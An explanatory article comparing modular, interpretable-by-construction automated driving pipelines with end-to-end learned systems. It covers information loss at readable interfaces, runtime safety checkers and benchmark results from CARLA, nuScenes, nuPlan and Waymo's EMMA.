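# Will interpretable-by-construction AI architectures stay competitive with end-to-end systems?

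## What do "modular", "end-to-end" and "interpretable by construction" mean?

An automated driving system turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers build such systems in two main ways. In a modular pipeline, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each part passes the next a result that a person can read. In an end-to-end system, training uses errors in the driving to adjust everything between the sensors and the final action together. Developers of other AI systems, including language models, face the same choice between building a system from parts that people can inspect and letting training determine what happens inside it. Driving is the field where companies have tried both approaches at scale.

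### One left turn, two systems

Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side road it will enter. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the layers of a conventional pipeline, and we can follow the turn through them in order, using invented figures.

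Sensing collects camera images, distance points from a laser scanner (lidar), and radar readings of range and speed. Localisation compares these with a stored map to find the vehicle's exact position. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects: one car, 45 metres away and approaching at 13 metres per second, and one pedestrian, standing half a metre back from the road. Prediction forecasts what each object will do over the next several seconds. The oncoming car will reach the junction in about three and a half seconds, and the pedestrian will probably stay put, with perhaps a one in five chance of stepping out. Planning uses the forecasts and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. In this case, the vehicle waits for the oncoming car to pass, then turns slowly enough that it could stop before reaching the pedestrian. Control converts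 the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake.

An interface is the data one part passes to the next, and in a modular system people fix its format in advance. If the car sets off towards the pedestrian, an engineer can check the object list in the log. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the fault is in perception, and otherwise it is in a later part. The format also limits what information gets through. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label and leaves out the surrounding scene. A pedestrian's glance at the traffic therefore reaches the planner only if somebody made a field for it.

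A pure end-to-end network takes the camera frames, the car's own motion and a route instruction, and returns steering and acceleration without producing a list of objects. It needs the route instruction because the same view of a junction is compatible with going left, right or straight on. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early networks copying human drivers ran into this ambiguity until researchers also gave them a high-level command. The network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic. For the car to react to the pedestrian, some of the numbers in those layers must change when the pedestrian is there, but nobody has specified which numbers or in what form.

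Training usually starts with imitation. The network produces a steering and acceleration command for a recorded scene, and the training program measures how far that command is from what the human driver did. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each adjustable number would affect the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. If human drivers slow down for people at the kerb, a network that also slows down scores a lower error, even though no one has labelled the pedestrians. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage of reinforcement learning, often in simulated rare events, which rewards the network for safety margins and smoothness instead of for matching a human driver.

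End-to-end driving is nearly forty years old. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a Carnegie Mellon University network with 29 hidden units that chose among 45 steering directions, using a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser grid of laser distances. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it steered a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed system at the same university drove the path twice as fast, but such systems had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour. A year later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported speeds of up to 20 miles per hour after less than five minutes of training on a human driver's example. Two later networks, DAVE in 2004 and NVIDIA's successor to it in 2016, steered from camera images alone, but modular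 pipelines remained dominant. End-to-end driving reached a larger scale in 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network that had learned from the company's fleet. Nebot and Berrio Perez call such networks large driving models, by analogy with large language models.

### Four designs on one scale

The meaning of "end-to-end" has broadened over time, and Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded. In its narrowest sense it means a direct mapping from sensors to controls, but they apply it to any learned system whose training centres on the final driving behaviour. Many of those systems still produce maps, objects and forecasts internally. Knowing which parts of a system are trained together and what the planner takes as input is more informative than the label.

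| Design | Training | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Separately built modules | Each part has its own target | Readable results: objects, forecasts, a map |
| Jointly trained modules | All parts learn together for the sake of the final plan, usually with extra targets for each part | Largely learned vectors, from which the system also decodes readable results |
| One network with readable side outputs | All parts learn together, with extra targets for the side outputs | Internal features only; the side outputs go to a screen, a log or a safety check |
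| One network without readable outputs | Everything learns from the driving target alone | Internal features only, and often there is no distinct planner |

Most of the industry used separately built modules when Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) published *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Teams can work on such modules independently, but each module is optimized for its own target. The paper's alternative, UniAD, is the standard example of joint training. It has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy (which patches of ground will have something on them), followed by a planner. The modules communicate mainly through "queries", lists of learned numbers, with one list for each car, pedestrian or lane. A query can hold more information than a box and a label, and training can adjust it to suit the planner. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026)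 calls this family "modular end-to-end".

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) starts from UniAD and removes the connections between its modules. The map, motion forecasts, occupancy grid and planner all branch off one shared set of features, and the planner uses none of the other three outputs. ALVINN belongs in the last row of the table. The two middle rows are hybrid systems, a term that also covers any end-to-end network with a separate safety checker.

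### The editing test

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as intrinsic, or interpretable by construction, if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The same test can be applied to cars. A car that displays a box around a pedestrian may or may not use that box to drive. The box passes the test if modifying it directly alters how the car drives.

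Deleting a pedestrian from the object list of a modular pipeline makes the planner plan a turn as if the kerb were empty, so the list passes the test. PARA-Drive's side outputs fail it, because deleting the pedestrian from them does not change how the car drives. Weng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an operator can switch those outputs off while the car is moving, and the planner then runs nearly three times as fast as UniAD. The side outputs do matter during training. When the researchers left out motion forecasting, the collision rate of the planned paths on recorded drives rose from 0.20 to 0.60 per cent. Learning to forecast motion evidently improves the shared features, but the car does not use the displayed forecast to choose its path.

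UniAD only partly passes the test, which requires a part to be both readable and in use. In its last step, the planner shifts the path away from any area the occupancy map marks as occupied, so editing the map changes where the car goes. Most of what passes between the modules, however, is queries. Changing a query also changes the driving, but nobody can read a query directly, so the change is hard to interpret.

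The alternative is post hoc explanation, which uses a separate tool to explain a model after training. Some tools vary the input and record how the output changes, such as by masking the pedestrian in the camera image to see whether the steering changes. Others examine the model's internals, as Pomerleau did by hand with ALVINN when he plotted the weights of individual hidden units. One unit responded to a road on the left of the image and favoured a sharp left turn. Another responded to three different road positions, and its camera weights were hard to interpret on their own. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Gao and colleagues regard the gap between explanation and computation as the basic weakness of post hoc methods, since most of them work with an approximation of the model. A tool may show that some internal numbers correlate with pedestrians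 without establishing that the network uses them. Tools that alter internal components and measure the effect give better evidence, but each result covers such a small part of the network that it is difficult to combine them into an account of the whole.

Passing the editing test can also be a matter of degree. The clearest case is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first computes a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. If $g$ turns the input $x$ into concepts and $f$ turns concepts into an answer, the output is $y = f(g(x))$. Because the named concepts may leave out something useful, some designers add a second route, called a bypass channel, so that $y = f(c, z)$, where $c$ is the concepts and $z$ is a set of unlabelled numbers. A driving planner that received both the object list and the raw camera features would have a bypass channel.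 If someone deleted a pedestrian from the list, the car might still brake, so the list would no longer account for the decision. Gao and colleagues still class such models as intrinsic, but as giving up some fidelity for capability. How much an edit changes the output must then be measured case by case.

### Adding an independent checker

An independent checker tests each proposed action against explicit limits before the car carries it out. The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes. It has three components: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple controller that can bring the system to a safe state, and a monitor that switches control between them. The limits can be simple, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The paper's own trials used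 only an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

At the junction, the checker would compare the proposed trajectory with its own measurement of the pedestrian's position and order a stop if the two came too close. It doesn't need access to the driving system's internals, so it can work with any of the four designs, including a network with no readable outputs. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a looser variant at NVIDIA, where an end-to-end network runs beside a conventional rule-based system and control passes to the rules when confidence in the network drops. One attraction of a checker is that developers could retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety argument, because that argument concerns the checker. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions needed to reuse the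 argument in this way.

Adding a checker doesn't make the driving network any less opaque. The checker's log records that a proposed path broke the distance limit, but not why the network proposed it.

### Capability cost

The capability cost of a transparent design is the capability it gives up to be transparent. It can be stated as the loss in performance at a fixed amount of computing power, or as the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the transparent model needs to reach the same performance. Gao and colleagues use "alignment tax" for one source of this cost, which is that forcing internal representations to align with human concepts can limit what a model can express or require extra labelled data.

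A gap that looks negligible on a benchmark can take a lot of extra compute to close. Suppose that error falls with training compute $C$ in proportion to $C^{-a}$, and that the transparent model makes $r$ times as many errors as the ordinary one at every level of compute. To catch up, it needs $r^{1/a}$ times the compute. With 10 per cent more errors ($r = 1.1$) and $a = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 1.2. With $a = 0.1$, where extra compute reduces error only slightly, the multiplier is about 2.6.

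### Who is responsible for the driving

Comparisons between driving systems also depend on whether a person is supervising. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines the standard scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the scale in plain language in *Levels of Automation*. Up to Level 2, the person drives and the software assists, even though at Level 2 it handles steering and speed together. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 extends this to everywhere.

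The levels describe intended roles, not architecture. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. Carmakers now sell or plan what Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++", in which the software performs nearly the whole driving task in a city while a person watches and stays responsible. If such a car sets off towards the pedestrian at the kerb, the person behind the wheel is supposed to brake. In a driverless car at Level 4, nobody is there to do it. The crash rate of a Level 2 system therefore depends on both the software and its supervisor, and can't be compared directly with the rate of a driverless system.

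## Why would a human-readable interface cost performance?

The designer of the object list for the left turn must decide in advance what information the planner will receive. The list reduces performance if it omits something useful, passes on a mistake, or is filled in by a detector that learned a slightly different task from the one the planner needs.

### What the format leaves out

Let $X$ be the full sensor data and $Z = g(X)$ the interface, where $g$ stands for everything perception does to turn images into a list. A policy is a rule that picks an action from its input. Every policy that reads only the list is also a policy on the sensor data, because a system with the sensor data can always compute the list and then apply the same rule. The policies on the list are therefore a subset of the policies on the sensor data, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of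 the whole set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi(g(X)))\big] \;\le\; \max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\mu(X))\big]$$

Here $U$ measures how well the drive turns out, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations. The two sides are equal only if all scenes that produce the same list share a best action.

The pedestrian at the kerb shows how a performance gap can arise, again with invented figures. Suppose half the people who stand there are watching the traffic, and 2 per cent of them step out. The other half are looking at their phones, and 38 per cent of them step out. Both groups get the same bounding box, so the planner can only use the average risk of 20 per cent. Waiting adds 1 unit of delay. Going adds none if the pedestrian stays put and 10 units, for an emergency stop, if they step out. With only the box, going adds 2 units on average, so the car always waits, which adds 1. A car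 that also detects gaze goes when the pedestrian is watching the traffic (0.2 units on average) and waits otherwise (1 unit), for an overall average of 0.6. Leaving gaze out of the interface therefore adds an average of 0.4 units of delay per pedestrian.

If the penalty for an emergency stop were 100 units, the car would wait for both groups even if it knew about gaze. Omitted information matters only when it would change the action. Adding a gaze field would fix only this case, and a ball rolling into the road would need another field.

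Weng and colleagues measured something close to this gap while designing PARA-Drive. They cut the planner off from the shared image features and gave it the output of one other module at a time, either in readable form or as learned vectors. When the planner still had the shared features, its path was on average 0.53 metres from the human driver's, with collisions in 0.13 per cent of cases.

| Planner's only view of the scene | Readable form | Learned vectors |
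|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for other road users | 1.10 m, 0.97% collisions | 0.54 m, 0.14% collisions |
| Map | 1.59 m, 1.22% | 0.58 m, 0.20% |
| Occupancy | 3.26 m, 1.85% | 0.78 m, 0.38% |

Unlike the readable forms, the vectors recover most of the loss. The comparison puts the readable forms at a disadvantage, because a working pipeline would pass on all three together. The test is also open-loop, meaning that it compares planned paths with a recording, so the car's choices never change the scene.

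Learned interfaces discard information too. *MOJITO* (2026) criticises end-to-end designs that give the planner one compact feature map, or flatten lidar points into an overhead picture and lose fine geometry. By the inequality, the best possible policy with a wider channel is at least as good as the best with a narrower one, but training on finite data may not find it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) varied the channel's width and tested the planner in closed loop, where the car's actions affect what happens next, on 220 short simulated routes. When the planner received all 10,000 cells of an overhead feature grid, it completed 36 per cent of the routes. Hiding the outer strips of the grid and merging the remaining cells into 375 patches raised this to 57 per cent, but with 240 patches it fell to 41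 per cent.

Their explanation is that a planner that can attend to 10,000 locations memorises landmarks that happened to accompany the right action in training. Its attention often peaked on distant or hidden areas that were irrelevant to the manoeuvre. Hiding the outer strips after training, without retraining the planner, raised success from 36 to 41 per cent. The open-loop error did not reveal the problem, since it was almost the same with the full grid (1.45 metres) as with 375 patches (1.43 metres). A narrow interface can therefore help a learner, at least when the data are limited, but this one is not human-readable because the patches are still learned vectors.

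A readable format may also limit performance less than errors in the information put into it. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a planner that receives the true state of the scene in symbolic form. On a set of difficult scenarios, it scored 56.6 out of 100, compared with 49.2 for the paper's best camera-based planner. No real car has a perfect object list, though, and errors in the list also reduce performance.

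### Errors that pass down the chain

If perception, prediction, planning and control each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, and any failure spoils the drive, the whole chain works $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ of the time. It therefore fails nearly four times as often as any single stage. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) attribute both cumulative errors and unstable training to the sequential layout.

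Real failures are not independent. Heavy rain at night, for example, can make both the detector and the forecaster fail at the same time. The chain would work 99 per cent of the time if the four stages always failed together, and 96 per cent if no two ever did. Independence, which also gives about 96 per cent, is therefore close to the worst case, provided each stage really does achieve 99 per cent in the finished system.

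A module may perform worse in a full system than it did when tested alone. A forecaster that scored 99 per cent on hand-corrected tracks will probably do worse on a real tracker's output, where a car's heading is a few degrees off. Joint training is one remedy, because it exposes the later modules to the earlier modules' errors during training. Hu and colleagues had to adjust UniAD's training targets to account for these errors. A forecast that starts from a slightly wrong position and must still match the recorded path exactly will contain impossible swerves, so they smoothed the targets into paths a vehicle could follow from the wrong start. The error at the end of the forecasts fell by 8.4 per cent.

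Not every failure makes the car drive worse. Missing a parked car on the far side of a barrier doesn't affect the plan, and a later component can sometimes recover from an error that does matter. Hu and colleagues describe scenes in which UniAD's tracker missed an object entirely and the planned path was still reasonable.

Errors also compound in end-to-end systems, but over time instead of across stages. As Guan and colleagues explain, a network that imitates human drivers is trained on few recordings of a car already drifting out of its lane. A small error takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. Removing the interfaces doesn't fix this, so developers have to add examples of recovery to the training data. The 96 per cent calculation is better read as a warning about testing modules separately than as an estimate of how much performance a pipeline loses.

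### A detector trained for a different job

If there are 20 objects around the junction, one detector might find 19 and miss the pedestrian, while another finds 17 and misses three parked cars down the road. If every object counts equally, the first scores 95 per cent and the second 85, so an engineer choosing by score will install the first, which endangers the pedestrian.

Published systems show some of this mismatch. The version of PARA-Drive with a smaller image network detects objects less well than UniAD (0.32 against 0.38 on the standard precision score), yet its planned paths are closer to the human driver's and collide less often. The two systems differ in other ways, so these results can't be attributed to the detector alone. Holtz and colleagues point to a more specific conflict. A finer grid helps a detector, which examines one small area at a time, but it gives the planner, which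 has to search the whole scene, more places to go wrong. *Perception in Plan* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch by directing perception towards points along candidate paths, and its driving score drops when ordinary attention replaces that guidance.

Better perception usually means better driving. When Zhang and colleagues trained a planner's features to resemble those of a strong pre-trained vision model, its overhead map of the scene became more accurate and its driving score rose by 5.4 points. When they used an untrained model as the target, map accuracy and driving score both fell. The two goals conflict when engineers have to choose which errors to remove next.

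A team can reduce the mismatch and keep the readable interface by weighting detection errors according to their effect on the plan, or by training the detector and planner jointly. But if joint training uses only the driving error, the field labelled "pedestrian position" can stop matching the pedestrian's actual position. Also training on the extra human-labelled targets described earlier prevents this.

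### What structure gives back

An object list leaves out a van's colour, so a planner that reads the list doesn't have to learn separately that red and blue vans call for the same braking. Each example of braking for one van teaches it about vans of every colour, so in principle it needs less data.

Structure also gives a system more to learn from. A recorded drive gives the planner perhaps six points of a path to imitate for each scene, while labels for the same scene can cover dozens of objects and every patch of ground. Guan and colleagues describe a way to use this extra information in training without keeping the structure in the finished car. Researchers first train a "teacher" that has access to the true state of the simulated world, then train a camera-based network to copy it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) similarly uses the system's own perception outputs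 in training, penalising planned paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other vehicles.

The best-known tests of these benefits are now dated. In 2023 Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of tasks on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. A planner trained alone had a collision rate of 0.773 per cent. The rate fell to 0.717 per cent when tracking, mapping and motion forecasting were linked to the planner, and to 0.430 per cent when occupancy prediction was added. Tracking and mapping helped mostly indirectly, by cutting the error of the motion forecasts by nearly 10 per cent. A version with the same tasks on separate branches did worse than the planner alone, at 0.941 per cent. Hu and colleagues concluded that the tasks have to be connected in a way that helps planning.

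A year later Weng and colleagues lowered UniAD's collision rate by removing parts of it. By their stricter measure, the full system had a collision rate of 0.40 per cent. The rate fell to 0.30 without the link from the map to motion forecasting, to 0.16 without the last step, which moves the path off occupied ground, and to 0.13 without either. The map vectors on that link were noisy, and the last step, which was not used in training, tended to produce zigzag paths near groups of objects. Most further changes to the links made little difference, but feeding the readable map into motion forecasting raised the rate to 0.63 per cent.

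The tasks were still important as training targets. When no task was linked to the planner, leaving out occupancy prediction raised the collision rate from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent, about as much as leaving out motion forecasting did. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the planned path strayed from its lane two and a half times as often. Once motion forecasting was reconnected to the planner, leaving out occupancy prediction did not worsen performance.

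Separate branches came out worst in 2023 and best in 2024. The measurement may be part of the reason. Weng and colleagues found that UniAD's scoring method gave the human driver's recorded path a collision rate of 0.38 per cent, because it ignored the car's heading and used half-metre grid cells. Differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to trust with that method. Even with corrected scoring, a planner that used only data on the car's own motion, with no cameras, had half UniAD's collision rate across the whole test set, but six times UniAD's rate on turns and lane changes.

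In later experiments, the readable tasks mattered less. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reported that a planner that needed no hand-labelled 3D boxes had 39 per cent fewer collisions than UniAD at three seconds in open-loop tests. Holtz and colleagues kept object detection as a training target but dropped the other tasks, which had slowed the system and brought no clear gain in closed-loop tests. Zhang and colleagues published the most direct comparison in October 2026. Their planner scored 82.6 without perception targets and 83.6 with them. When they also trained its features to match a pre-trained vision model, the best scores were 89.1 without perception targets and 89.3 with them. The targets still helped when the vision model was a poor match, raising the lowest score from 86.4 to 88.8. Human labels seem to have supplied general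 visual knowledge that a planner can now get elsewhere.

The replacement signals need not be readable. *NTR* (2026) trains a compact set of scene vectors by making a decoder rebuild features of the scene from those vectors alone, then drops the parts needed only for training when the car drives. Training for readability also does not always hurt performance. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) added a training term that makes each feature respond to a distinct part of the image, and the car committed fewer infractions in simulation. However, those features have no names, and the system does not base its driving on a list that anyone could edit.

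### The bitter lesson and a reply

The shrinking value of hand-chosen tasks fits a pattern that the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. They plan as if computing power were fixed, but it keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it does better. Sutton's examples are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997. He wants developers to build in only search and learning, and to leave out concepts such as "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". A driving pipeline passes similar information between its modules.

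The argument generalizes from a handful of fields. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but in his experience they do in practice, because time spent on one leaves less for the other.

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the human design had only moved elsewhere. Image networks succeeded because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Brooks expected that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, the training regime and the labels, so he wanted to compare the total cost of each approach, including engineers' time, data and electricity. His point about hidden human input has held up better than his prediction that ever-larger training runs were unsustainable, since budgets have kept growing. *The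 human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* quotes Sutton conceding that language models, too, are a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. A driving network that imitates people also relies on human knowledge.

A reader's comment under Brooks's post offers the most useful test for an interface: built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Telling a network that objects can appear anywhere passes this test easily, but an object list with no field for gaze fails it whenever gaze should change the plan. The 375 patches of Holtz and colleagues did well because they limited how much the planner could memorise and let training determine what to keep. Brooks's reply defends structure well, but it doesn't establish that the structure should be human-readable.

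### Readable outputs the planner can ignore

A bypass channel, which gives the planner learned features of the scene along with the list $Z$, can recover information that the list leaves out. By the earlier inequality, the best possible policy with both inputs is at least as good as the best with the list alone. PARA-Drive's planner drives well on the features alone.

Giving the planner the shared features as well as the readable list makes the system less transparent. If the pedestrian is in both, training the planner to reduce driving error doesn't particularly push it to rely on the list. Consistent with this, Weng and colleagues found that adding the readable map or occupancy grid barely changed the driving when the planner already had the shared features. The readable outputs come from the same features, so they show that information about the pedestrian was available, but not whether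 the planner used it.

In the UniAD scenes where the tracker missed an object and the car still planned a sensible path, the bypass made the driving more robust. But an engineer who later read the object list would find neither the missed object nor a reason for the car's path.

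## Which design drives better in simulators and benchmarks?

Researchers have compared complete modular systems with complete end-to-end ones in simulators and on recorded drives since 2017, and the ranking has depended a great deal on the kind of test. The UniAD and PARA-Drive experiments don't show which design drives better, because they altered one link inside a planner at a time.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

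Open-loop tests, as mentioned earlier, compare a system's planned paths with a recorded drive, while in closed-loop tests, usually run in a simulator, the car carries out its plans. Let $s$ be a situation, $\pi(s)$ the system's planned path, $h(s)$ the human's path and $d$ the distance between them. The two tests measure

$$\text{open-loop error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim h}\big[d(\pi(s), h(s))\big], \qquad \text{closed-loop score} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[U(s)\big]$$

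where $U$ again stands for how well the drive goes. The first average covers situations that the human driver got into, and the second covers situations that the system gets itself into.

The left turn, with invented figures, shows how open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. One planner gives the pedestrian an extra second before setting off. At 5 metres per second, it then trails the human driver by 5 metres, which is a large open-loop error for a safe turn. Another planner copies the human almost exactly but errs 5 centimetres to the right every half second. Its open-loop error stays tiny because the test keeps resetting it to the recorded position. In closed loop the errors add up, and if the planner never learned to steer back, it is 1.5 metres off course after 15 seconds.

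Closed-loop testing needs a simulated world, though. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that simulated streets and drivers still differ from real ones, while recordings are real and easy to replay. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop tests on similar grounds, and attributes their poor results to the choice of scenes and measures.

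### Three drivers in one simulator

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open simulator of the same name and compared three driving systems on the same tasks. The first was a modular pipeline. One network, trained on 2,500 labelled images, sorted every pixel of the camera image into five classes, such as road and moving object, and a rule-based planner then switched between five states, including "road-following" and "hazard-stop". The second system was a single network that learned from 14 hours of human driving to turn a camera image, the car's speed and a route command into steering, throttle and brake. The third was also a single network, but it learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 12 days of driving.

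A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something on the way, and the cars could ignore traffic lights. These are the success rates on the hardest task, driving across town among cars and pedestrians:

| Conditions | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 2% |
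| New town | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town and new weather | 44% | 42% | 4% |

The modular pipeline and the imitation network performed about equally well overall, but they failed in different ways. The rest of the pipeline worked when its perception stage found the road, but otherwise the driving rules lacked the information they needed. On an empty, straight road in the new town and new weather, the pipeline reached its goal 50 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the imitation network.

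The pipeline avoided collisions better than the imitation network, but only in familiar conditions. In the training conditions it drove 16.4 kilometres between collisions with other cars and 18.9 between collisions with pedestrians, against 3.3 and 6.4 for the imitation network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that sudden braking is rare in recorded driving, so a network is trained on few examples of it. A hand-written rule to stop for obstacles works without examples, provided the system detects the obstacle. In the new town the pipeline's advantage disappeared, and both systems hit a car about every half kilometre.

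All three systems are tiny by current standards, so their success rates are only of historical interest. The set-up is still better in one way than many later comparisons, because the modular system had to do its own perception.

### Good scores with no cameras

For several years, researchers usually tested end-to-end planners open-loop on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its plans were about 20 per cent closer to the human driver's than those of planners that used camera or lidar data.

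Li and colleagues thought the past path might reveal the answer, since a human had driven it, so they removed it and kept only speed, acceleration, heading and the route command. The blind network, which they call Ego-MLP, still performed about as well as the other systems. In the table, UniAD and VAD (a similar system with map and object outputs) also receive the car's motion data, as does BEV-Planner, a simple network that Li and colleagues built without perception or prediction tasks.

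| Planner | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Path crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| BEV-Planner | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

The main reason is that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. The ranking changes in the road-edge column, a measure that Li and colleagues added. Among the planners that use camera input, UniAD is worst by distance but best at staying on the road. The two systems that learned to draw a map cross the edge less often than the two that didn't. This is modest evidence in favour of structure, since cars may legitimately cross some of the marked edges.

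Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank images. Its perception collapsed, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they instead set the car's speed to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd. On these scenes, VAD's plans depended mostly on the speed it was given, though an engineer who saw detected cars and lanes on its display could easily have assumed that the plans depended on those detections.

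### A rule-based planner beats the learned ones

The nuPlan benchmark offers open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same material, 1,300 hours of real driving cut into 15-second scenarios. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to test a formula for following traffic that dates from 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It sets the car's acceleration along the middle of its lane:

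$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. People choose $a$, the maximum acceleration, and $\delta$, which controls how the acceleration decreases as the car nears its target speed. On an open road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until $v = v_0$. If the gap shrinks to $s^*$, that term reaches 1 and a moving car brakes.

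Their own planner, PDM-Closed, builds on this formula, and every step can be inspected. It picks a lane along the route and assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and simulates each for four seconds. A hand-written function scores the candidates for safety, progress and comfort. The car follows the best one, but brakes hard if the simulation predicts a collision within two seconds.

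| Planner | Method | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, sees only the route and its own motion | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The ranking in one column is nearly the reverse of the ranking in the other. In one scenario, IDM stayed safely on the road but got a very poor open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but within half a second of simulated driving it was extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road.

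The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, so a team had to do well on both to win. Dauner and colleagues took first place among 25 teams with a hybrid in which a learned network adjusts PDM-Closed's path only beyond the first two seconds. The simulated car's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the network raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving. When the network adjusted the whole path, the closed-loop score dropped from 92 to 58.

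This was a real defeat for the learned planners of 2023, but not for end-to-end driving, because every planner in the table received the true positions of other road users and an accurate map. The comparison therefore tested planning with perfect perception. PDM-Closed also benefited from a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's. It never changes lanes, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that getting rule-based planners to work on real roads remains a significant challenge.

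### Waymo's EMMA

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite extreme at Waymo, the robotaxi company. EMMA is Google's Gemini language model, fine-tuned to drive. It receives camera video, a route command and the car's recent positions written as text, and it writes the next few seconds of the path as a list of coordinates. On nuScenes its average error was 0.32 metres, only slightly better than Ego-MLP's 0.35. A copy of EMMA that started without Gemini's prior training had an error of 0.37, slightly worse than Ego-MLP's.

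A second open-loop test is more informative because EMMA's competitors planned from a readable list of objects in the scene. They were MotionLM and Wayformer, two motion forecasters that Waymo adapted into planners. MotionLM's object list was about as good as such lists get, because Waymo made it with lidar and with software that used both earlier and later parts of the recording. Five seconds ahead, MotionLM's path was 0.696 metres from the human driver's, and Wayformer's was 0.628. EMMA, using only cameras and the same training data, was 0.681 metres away. After further training on Waymo's private recordings, its distance fell to 0.610 metres, and to 0.543 when it also wrote out its reasoning.

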